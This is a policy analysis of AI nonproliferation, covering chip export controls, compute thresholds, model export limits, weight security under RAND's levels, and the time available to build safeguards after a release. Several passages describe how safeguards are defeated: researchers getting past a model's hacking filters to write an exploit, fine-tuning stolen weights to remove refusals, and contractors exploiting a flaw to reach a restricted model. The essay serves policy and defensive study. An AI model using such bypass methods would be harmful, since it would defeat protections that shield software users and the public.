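Nonproliferation policy tries to limit which actors obtain a dangerous capability. In nuclear policy, inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, because nobody can build a bomb without one of them. AI has no single ingredient of that kind. An actor can train, distill, download, rent or steal a model, and each policy affects only some of these routes. Cheaper training weakens the policies that depend on training being expensive but makes little difference to the others.

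### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on Nvidia's powerful H200 chip and began reviewing export applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without explanation. The Chinese government had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

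At a quarter of their peak speed, ten thousand of these chips perform about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day. They could repeat the training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about four weeks, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them 15 months. The controls therefore don't prevent a large Chinese company from training a near-frontier model, but they do limit how many experiments it can run, how large its biggest runs can be and how many customers it can serve.

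If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, then by the formula in the previous section, halving a follower's compute puts it about 3.3 months further behind. Public races plausibly shorten a follower's lag by zero to one month. On these rough numbers, races offset at most a third of the delay from a fairly successful chip policy, one that halves followers' compute.

A Chinese company could also rent American chips in another country without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires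 licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the US government considers chips sent to these countries more likely than usual to be diverted.

The rule has its own compute threshold, which becomes less effective as training methods improve. It measures compute in "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million is roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek needed 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on chips of the same speed, so a customer just under the limit could do that in five months. If methods improve threefold a year, training an equally good model on the same number of chips would take 51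 days one year later and 17 days two years later.

Chip controls hardly affect someone who wants to use a finished model. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits in the memory of 35 H100s, less than a twentieth of the number the rule treats as significant.

### Thresholds based on training compute

*Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

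A compute threshold determines which developers have to take precautions, but it doesn't close any route to a capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for thresholds because compute is objective and measurable, and because a regulator can act early. A regulator who relies on test results has to wait until there is a model to test.

Nonproliferation gets harder because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $25 million at the chip prices used earlier. A year later, at the same chip prices, training a model with that capability would cost about $8 million under the lowest estimate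 and about $420,000 under the highest.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.8 million |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | $250,000 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | $7,000 |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP would after two years miss any developer who reached that capability with between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep covering the capability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to a ninth, which would also cover many ordinary models.

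Some strong models already fall below the EU's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, yet it scored within a few points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to identify the model and justify the designation.

Developers who build on existing models stay much further below the compute threshold. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model for "sovereign" national use whose developers continued training an existing model. They used about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to obtain frontier capability without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more compute when running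 it. None of the threshold regimes in its survey imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

These gaps led Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, to call fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds are meant to catch the first models at a new level of capability, and that later copies are a separate problem. Heim and Pilz argue that oversight of a few large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because the largest compute investors usually reach new capabilities first. If those developers have to test their models and report the results, governments learn about new capabilities before smaller developers can build them.

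That reply is sound for general-purpose models, but it depends on where the threshold is set. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. Some of these advanced the frontier, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed them, though the EU's lower threshold would probably have caught them. Specialised biological tools can be dangerous with far less compute, and no practical threshold would cover them.

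The two purposes also require the threshold to move in opposite directions, so one number can't serve both. A threshold meant for the frontier has to rise as budgets grow, or it will cover dozens of unremarkable models, while one meant to contain a particular capability has to fall. Political pressure in Europe has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had not committed to an update.

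### Risks from small models

Lowering thresholds far enough to cover small models would create other problems, as a January 2026 study from the research organisation RAND illustrates. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on consumer hardware. It collected the scores of over 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.

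Puri then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based each simulation on a real case, such as the network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit. Puri divided the campaign into tasks, such as writing posts or generating images, and measured how much computing each task required on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. To allow for uncertainty, Puri varied the length of the posts, the size of the model and other details. Most of the campaigns could run on a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop computer. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign.

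Each of the legitimate workloads that Puri measured, including protein prediction and call-centre transcription, used more compute than any of the campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a great deal of research and business.

The study shows that these campaigns need little compute, but it doesn't show that small models would carry them out well. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that they would, and that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. The tenfold fall is also in the size of the finished model, not in the compute used to train it. A developer can improve a small model by training it for longer or distilling a larger one, so the figure doesn't measure what training races contribute. Fraud and disinformation are also not the capabilities that most concern supporters of nonproliferation. A model that could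 help design a pathogen might need to be much larger, at least at first.

### Limits on exporting and releasing models

In June 2026, the US government briefly applied export controls to a model itself. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use either version, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

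The government issued the order after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the order could not withhold the ability that prompted it, because other models already had that ability.

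An administration official gave a different justification to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official wanted the models locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. On that view, the order only had to give the government time. It did, but it also took the models away from American companies that were using them for defence.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

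The order temporarily closed two routes, buying access to these models and distilling them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days after Fable 5's release, and the model scored higher than Fable 5 on a general index. The 19-day suspension covered about an eighth of that period. A permanent ban on foreign access would have hindered distillers for longer, but it would have cost Anthropic most of its foreign business in the model, and distillers could still have used other American models.

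Controls on weights have had less effect. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added an export control on model weights. The control covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains, so it never applied to published weights. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the chip rule of November 2026 formally removed the control on weights.

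A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would close off the way most users get near-frontier capabilities without supervision. But an American ban would not bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models. In late 2026, such a ban could have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro would have stayed on the internet. A ban would have to include China to delay diffusion much.

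### Restraint in publishing methods

Developers can also keep their training methods secret. This slows reproduction but doesn't affect downloads or rented access, and it has little effect on distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already disclose little about how they train their best models, mainly for commercial reasons, while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish a good deal about theirs.

Secrecy appears to have delayed competitors by about six months for GPT-3, by Cottier's estimate, and by four months for o1, whose method DeepSeek had to work out for itself. Competitors would have learned what to look for from both product announcements. Withholding research delays competitors longer if the developer also keeps quiet about what its model can do, but then governments and defenders may not learn of those capabilities either.

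### International agreements

An international agreement could cover routes that one country's laws leave open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits on training compute. Miotti and Aguirre would each prohibit runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and regulate those above 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁵. The strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴, require oversight from 10²², and regulate clusters with the computing power of 16 H100s.

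Like the EU's threshold, all these limits weaken as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would fall below a 10²⁴ limit in 2.1 years. If it improves tenfold a year, that would take one year. The signatories would have to keep lowering the limit, restrict research into more efficient training methods, or both. Each reduction would bring more and smaller clusters under inspection.

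*The Closing Window* describes the end point, at which one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and controlling compute becomes infeasible. A rough calculation indicates when that might happen. A card with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, running at a quarter of that speed for a year, performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If training a model with a given capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP now, training methods would have to become about 6,300 times as efficient for the card to do it in a year. That would take about eight years if efficiency tripled every year, and just under four if it grew tenfold every year.

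The real wait could be longer, because some of the largest past efficiency gains were much smaller in small training runs, and a single card has little memory. Better cards would shorten the wait, and distillation could shorten it a great deal.

### Nonproliferation or adaptation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival states have kept from terrorists because terrorists with such weapons would threaten them all. They want governments to track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, developers to protect their model weights, and models to have safeguards against misuse. Their argument requires the few actors who can build dangerous models to keep them from everyone else, but it doesn't require every state to be kept from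 the frontier.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that falling costs make nonproliferation unworkable. The first model with a new capability is very expensive, but later ones cost much less, so governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to control a growing number of actors. Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to make society more resilient. This could include screening synthetic DNA orders to reduce biological risks and giving new tools to cyber defenders first.

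Defenders of open models question whether restricting them makes anyone safer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway, that outsiders can inspect and improve open ones, and that closed models would concentrate power in a few companies. Meta stood to gain commercially from this position, and in 2026 it kept its Muse Spark model closed. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked for evidence of marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models and web search, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it.

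That criticism was fair in 2024, but it is harder to defend for hacking now that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has written working browser exploits for about $1,000 each. The argument about power has held up better. A strict nonproliferation regime would leave the most capable models with a few companies and governments, and it would offer little protection if one of them misused its position.

Toner's case against permanent control looks right, and the evidence on diffusion makes it stronger than falling training costs alone would. If training costs fall threefold a year, someone with $1 million has to wait 4.2 years to train a model that costs $100 million today. But if a well-funded developer publishes the weights of a comparable model within four to eight months, nobody has to wait that long, and for most actors the buffer ends with that release.

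Delay still has value under Toner's conclusion because it gives more time to adapt, which is why Heim and Pilz recommend both delay and adaptation. They want leading developers to warn governments early and provide defensive tools, and they accept that governments may sometimes need to limit access to compute to gain time.

The disagreement is then about whether defenders can use the time. A company can fix a software flaw once someone finds it, so giving defenders access a few months early can permanently remove some of the danger. A vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a pathogen takes to spread. Heim and Pilz advise acting early against capabilities that heavily favour attackers. The case for nonproliferation remains strong for those capabilities, even if nonproliferation works for only a few years.

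### Whether to restrict the races

If governments banned training-efficiency races, or organisers stopped publishing the winning code, diffusion would slow only slightly. Ending the races would lengthen followers' lag by perhaps zero to one month. Most of the methods would still be available, because entrants mostly took them from published research. A ban would mainly hide the tested combination of methods, which matters most to people with small budgets, who are far from the frontier.

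Published work that adapts race results to large models matters more for nonproliferation than the races themselves. Muon, for example, did not work well in large models until Moonshot modified it. If restraint in publishing is useful at all, it is more useful at that stage, where a few companies make the decisions, than among volunteers who train models of 124 million parameters.

Races also help research. An 81-second speedrun entry on eight chips costs about 40 cents at the prices used earlier, so students can afford enough repeated runs to tell a real improvement from luck. Strong public baselines also make it harder to exaggerate a new method's advantage, as many optimizer papers have. For safety research, METR and Prime Intellect have used the speedrun to measure how well AI agents can do AI research, which governments need to know to anticipate faster progress. Cheap training also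 helps academics who study how models learn, since they can train many small models under controlled conditions.

Enforcement would be very hard. The speedrun uses half as many chips as the smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues would regulate, and an 81-second entry takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute at which they would begin overseeing training runs. US export regulations generally exempt information that is already public, including code in an open repository. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting compute can slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute for experiments. But that applies mainly to methods that have to be developed on large models or many chips, and the speedrun's methods need neither. An agent such as Claude Fable 5 can also recover much of a race's progress without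 seeing the entries, for about $5,000 in chip time.

The case for restriction rests on what future races might produce. Nobody can withdraw a published method, and AI agents can now run thousands of experiments in two weeks. The sixfold record of October 2026 came from a single entry, though its gain may not carry over to larger models. If a race produced a tenfold saving that worked at full scale, and the leaders already had it in private, then by the same formula publication would bring followers about 11 months closer to the frontier. A race in reinforcement learning for hacking or biology would be more worrying, because it could spread a dangerous capability directly.

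These possibilities justify caution about particular races but not a general ban. Organisers could keep dangerous tasks out of their contests and test an unusually large gain on bigger models before publishing it. Delaying publication briefly would give them time to consult leading developers and government evaluators. The delay would work only until someone else found the same method, and an organiser who waited too long could expect a rival to publish first.

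## How much protecting model weights achieves

Export licences and publication bans have no effect on a stolen copy of a model. Any attempt to limit who has a closed model therefore depends on weight security, the protection of its parameters against theft. Strong protection is expensive and slows research, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how soon other developers publish an equally good model.

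### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares stealing a frontier model with rebuilding one. Rebuilding takes the compute, data and methods that went into the original. Someone who steals the weights needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights' structure. RAND put the running cost at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, or less than $5,000 for a billion tokens. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

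The thief also escapes any safeguards that run on the developer's servers. For example, Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards that Claude Mythos 5 lacks, which hand risky requests in areas such as hacking and biology to an older, weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Someone who copied Fable's weights would get the model without that protection. A model may also be trained to refuse some requests, but a thief can try to remove this by fine-tuning.

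Thieves may even steal a model that nobody can buy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs computing power to run it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more AI chips to run Kimi K3. Even a criminal group could rent that many, but serving millions of users would take far more, and a cloud company might notice what it was hosting.

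Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the training code, data or staff needed to build a successor, so the stolen model gradually falls behind. The thief could still use it as an excellent teacher for distillation, because its full output probabilities and hidden reasoning would be readable. A company that already trains near-frontier models would therefore gain more from a theft than a criminal group would.

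*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate looks too high for a single model, since open-weight models currently match the frontier after four to eight months.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation, then defined a security level for each class. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers in the matching class, although RAND makes a weaker claim for the highest level.

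| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Example of a required measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee's access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
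| SL4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | State pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The most capable states can carry out SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve the largest ones for a handful of targets. Whether SL4 is enough against these states therefore depends on whether a frontier model is one of those targets.

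Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 2.8 terabytes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, enough for about 250,000 tokens of text, copying them would take 32 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would get in the way of legitimate use.

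RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but the top ones rest on disputed judgement. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Beyond those, some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

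### The level developers have reached

Developers don't publish which RAND security level they have reached. In a FAR.AI talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few had started on SL4. The talk is undated, and the estimate is one person's impression.

Anthropic has disclosed more than most developers. According to a blog account of its latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls somewhat short of it.

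Anthropic also narrowed that aim in May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders rather than only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". But the 2026 version of its policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, requires protection against insider threats and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. The August report still excludes sophisticated insiders, so the requirement presumably covers only less capable ones.

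In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic plans to substantially harden its internal systems by July 2027. It doubts that isolated networks, a central part of SL5, are feasible in the next one to two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made no public security commitments. Some of the necessary work, such as securing hardware suppliers and buildings, would probably take years.

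Outsiders can do little to check these claims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

SL3 could still be enough to stop extremists from stealing models that might help them make biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* points out that, by August 2025, several leading developers had acknowledged that their models might give such help to extremists, though not to states. If only extremists would gain from such a model, the developer has to protect it from them but not from intelligence agencies. However, the same article considers the companies' security claims weak.

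### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Other incidents involved information or access. A hacker reportedly obtained private information from OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and says they did not access any weights.

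The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and a state that had stolen a model would have no reason to announce it.

### How many months protection buys

Suppose a thief copies a model on the day its training ends. The thief then has a period of exclusive use, apart from the developer's own, until anyone can download an equally good model:

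exclusive time = months held before release + months until a public equivalent − months the thief needs to put the model to use.

If the developer holds the model for three months, an open-weight equivalent appears four months after release, and the thief needs one month to set it up, the exclusive time is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. Preventing the theft denies the thief those six months. With the same one-month setup, other cases give:

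| Time from release to public equivalent | No hold | 3-month hold | 7-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 8 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |

OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. Fable 5 was held for an estimated 114 days, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on a general index 148 days after Fable's release. A thief who stole Fable's weights at the start of the hold and took 30 days to set it up would have had 232 days, or 7.6 months, to use it before Kimi passed it. The lead in hacking could have lasted longer, because Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi's hacking ability before publishing the model.

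The table probably overstates the effect of a long hold, because followers keep improving while the leader waits. If followers would reach the model's level seven months after its training ended whatever the leader did, extending the hold from three months to five would shorten the lag after release from four months to two. The leader would still have seven months of exclusive use. A longer hold extends that period only if followers need the release to catch up, for example to distill the model or to learn that its capabilities are possible.

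Security that only delays a thief also has value, because each month of delay removes a month of exclusive use. A four-month delay would leave the thief in the first example with two months. A group that needed seven months to find chips and staff would gain no exclusive time.

Training-efficiency races hardly change the result. They plausibly shorten followers' lag by zero to one month, which would reduce the six months to no less than five. Defences against distillation have the opposite effect if they slow followers down, because a stolen model then stays exclusive for longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that closing off other ways to extract a model's abilities makes theft more attractive, so a developer that blocks distillation has more reason to protect its weights.

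### Whether fast diffusion makes weight security pointless

RAND accepts that there is no value in securing copies of a model whose weights are already public, and there is little value in securing an old model once a better one is available to download. For old models, then, a sceptic could rightly argue that spending years on reaching SL4 or SL5 makes little sense if the public gets an equivalent model within months.

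But developers keep making new models, so a thief with lasting access to a developer's systems could copy each one and, on the figures above, stay about six months ahead of the public indefinitely. METR estimates that the length of software tasks models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so the stolen model could handle tasks about three times as long as the best public model can. Lasting protection likewise brings a benefit with every new model, so its cost should be compared with the total benefit rather than with six months of benefit from one model.

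The protected months also come when defenders are least prepared. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to its models so they could secure critical software. Someone who stole the model at that stage could have searched the same software for flaws before the partners fixed them. A theft after the fixes had reached users would have done less damage.

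Theft by one state also differs from publication. When a developer publishes a model, defenders get it along with attackers, and anyone can find out what it can do. After a secret theft, potential victims may not know that they need to prepare. But the state has good reason to keep its copy to itself, so criminals and terrorists might never get it. A state whose companies are already close to the frontier also gains only a few months from the theft.

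Weight security therefore seems clearly worthwhile against criminals and terrorists, and the better-protected developers may already be able to stop many of them. Against a determined state, it matters most for unreleased models, and no developer claims to have adequate protection. Building that protection could easily take longer than the useful life of any current model, so the main reason to start now is to protect future models.

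### Confidential training methods

A thief could also steal the methods a developer used to train its model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this problem, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The paper notes that a stolen model is useful immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief later trains. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give better answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before it was published could have made each of their later models more useful.

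A thief needs enough compute, data and skilled staff to use a training method, so methods are worth little to a criminal group unless it can sell them. To a rival developer, they could be worth as much as a model. Suppose a follower obtained a year of the leader's private efficiency gains, a threefold improvement. With effective compute at the frontier growing 12-fold a year, the follower would save 5.3 months, according to the formula used earlier for followers' lag. That is close to the six months saved by stealing a model, but the follower would keep the benefit in its next models until competitors found the same methods.

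Methods are much harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep terabytes of weights on a few servers and monitor how much data leaves them. A method may fit into a few sentences, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. It also exists in code, documents and messages. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal details in casual conversation or a conference talk.

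The main defence is to give each person only the information they need. However, researchers often have to combine ideas from different areas, so strict separation slows their work. At the highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions, on-site housing and a ban on remote work. They accept that a developer might reasonably aim to protect its weights at SL4 but its methods only at the equivalent of SL2.

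A secret method is worth guarding only until others find it or something better, which can take anywhere from weeks to years. Public races shorten that time for methods that people can discover by training small models, such as optimizers and changes to architecture. If a leading laboratory was already using something like Muon in private, the secret lost much of its value once speedrun contributors, and then Moonshot, published the method.

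A developer that can keep only some of its methods secret would do best to protect those that public races are unlikely to uncover, such as methods for very large training runs, data selection and reinforcement learning. AI agents can now rediscover many small-model methods for a few thousand dollars, so keeping those secret will probably delay their spread less and less.

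## How much time developers have to put safeguards in place

After a leading developer releases a model with a dangerous new capability, other developers have recently taken about four to eight months to match it with a model that anyone can download. There is more time to prepare if the leading developer holds its model back before release. Whether that is enough time depends on what developers, governments and software companies have to do before then.

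### The work and how long it takes

Before a developer can put the right safeguards in place, it has to find out what its model can do. In August 2026, Zhipu warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

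Warning a government is quick, but the government then needs time to act. The Next Web reports that the United States has a voluntary 30-day review. During the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June, one official thought hardening national security systems might take weeks. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, too late to affect the release, since Zhipu's two-week delay had ended about three weeks earlier.

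Misuse filters, which check requests and answers for signs of harmful use, take weeks or months to build. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company had safeguards strong enough for the public release of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger filters 18 days later, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. After Amazon researchers got past those filters, Anthropic trained a new filter in less than three weeks.

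Fixing software involves more people. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who write a patch, and users then have to install it. By convention, the finder keeps the flaw secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. Attackers can be much faster. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that they exploited a flaw in the programming tool Marimo less than ten hours after its disclosure, and one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, after 20 hours.

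Biological defences take even longer to put in place. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms, but a buyer needs to find only one that doesn't. In May 2025, the White House ordered a revision of the American screening rules within 90 days but missed the deadline.

| Task | Time in known cases | Value once an equivalent open-weight model exists |
|---|---|---|
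| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Two weeks (GLM-5.3) | Tells defenders what to expect |
| Warning governments | 30 days for the US review, perhaps weeks more to act | Depends on what they do with the warning |
| Building misuse filters | About two months (Fable 5) | Little, because attackers can switch models |
| Patching a serious software flaw | Two weeks on average for the patch, longer for users to install it | Lasting |
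| Screening DNA orders | Over 90 days to revise the US rules alone | Lasting |

### Safeguards that outlast the lead

AISI points out that filters, monitoring and account bans work only while a developer controls access to its model. Even a developer that keeps its weights private loses much of the benefit of these safeguards once a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Software patches and DNA synthesis screening still help, because they work whichever model the attacker uses. A developer's own safeguards therefore mostly delay misuse, and the delay helps most if somebody uses it to improve defences such as patching and screening.

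Anyone with a model's weights can often remove its trained refusals with a little further training. Developers can partly address this by removing dangerous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models still lacked the knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. At the chip prices used earlier, that much training costs only about $30, so a determined group could afford much more. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering is less promising against hacking, since programmers and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

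### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, probably about seven weeks after it finished training the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic considered the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. The company published a 244-page description of the model without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before.

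Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners access, with up to $100 million in free use, according to Quartz (2026). The project had about 50 partners by late May, and a growing number of financial firms had access by early June.

In the first few weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

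Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious, which suggests about 3,900 serious flaws in all. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

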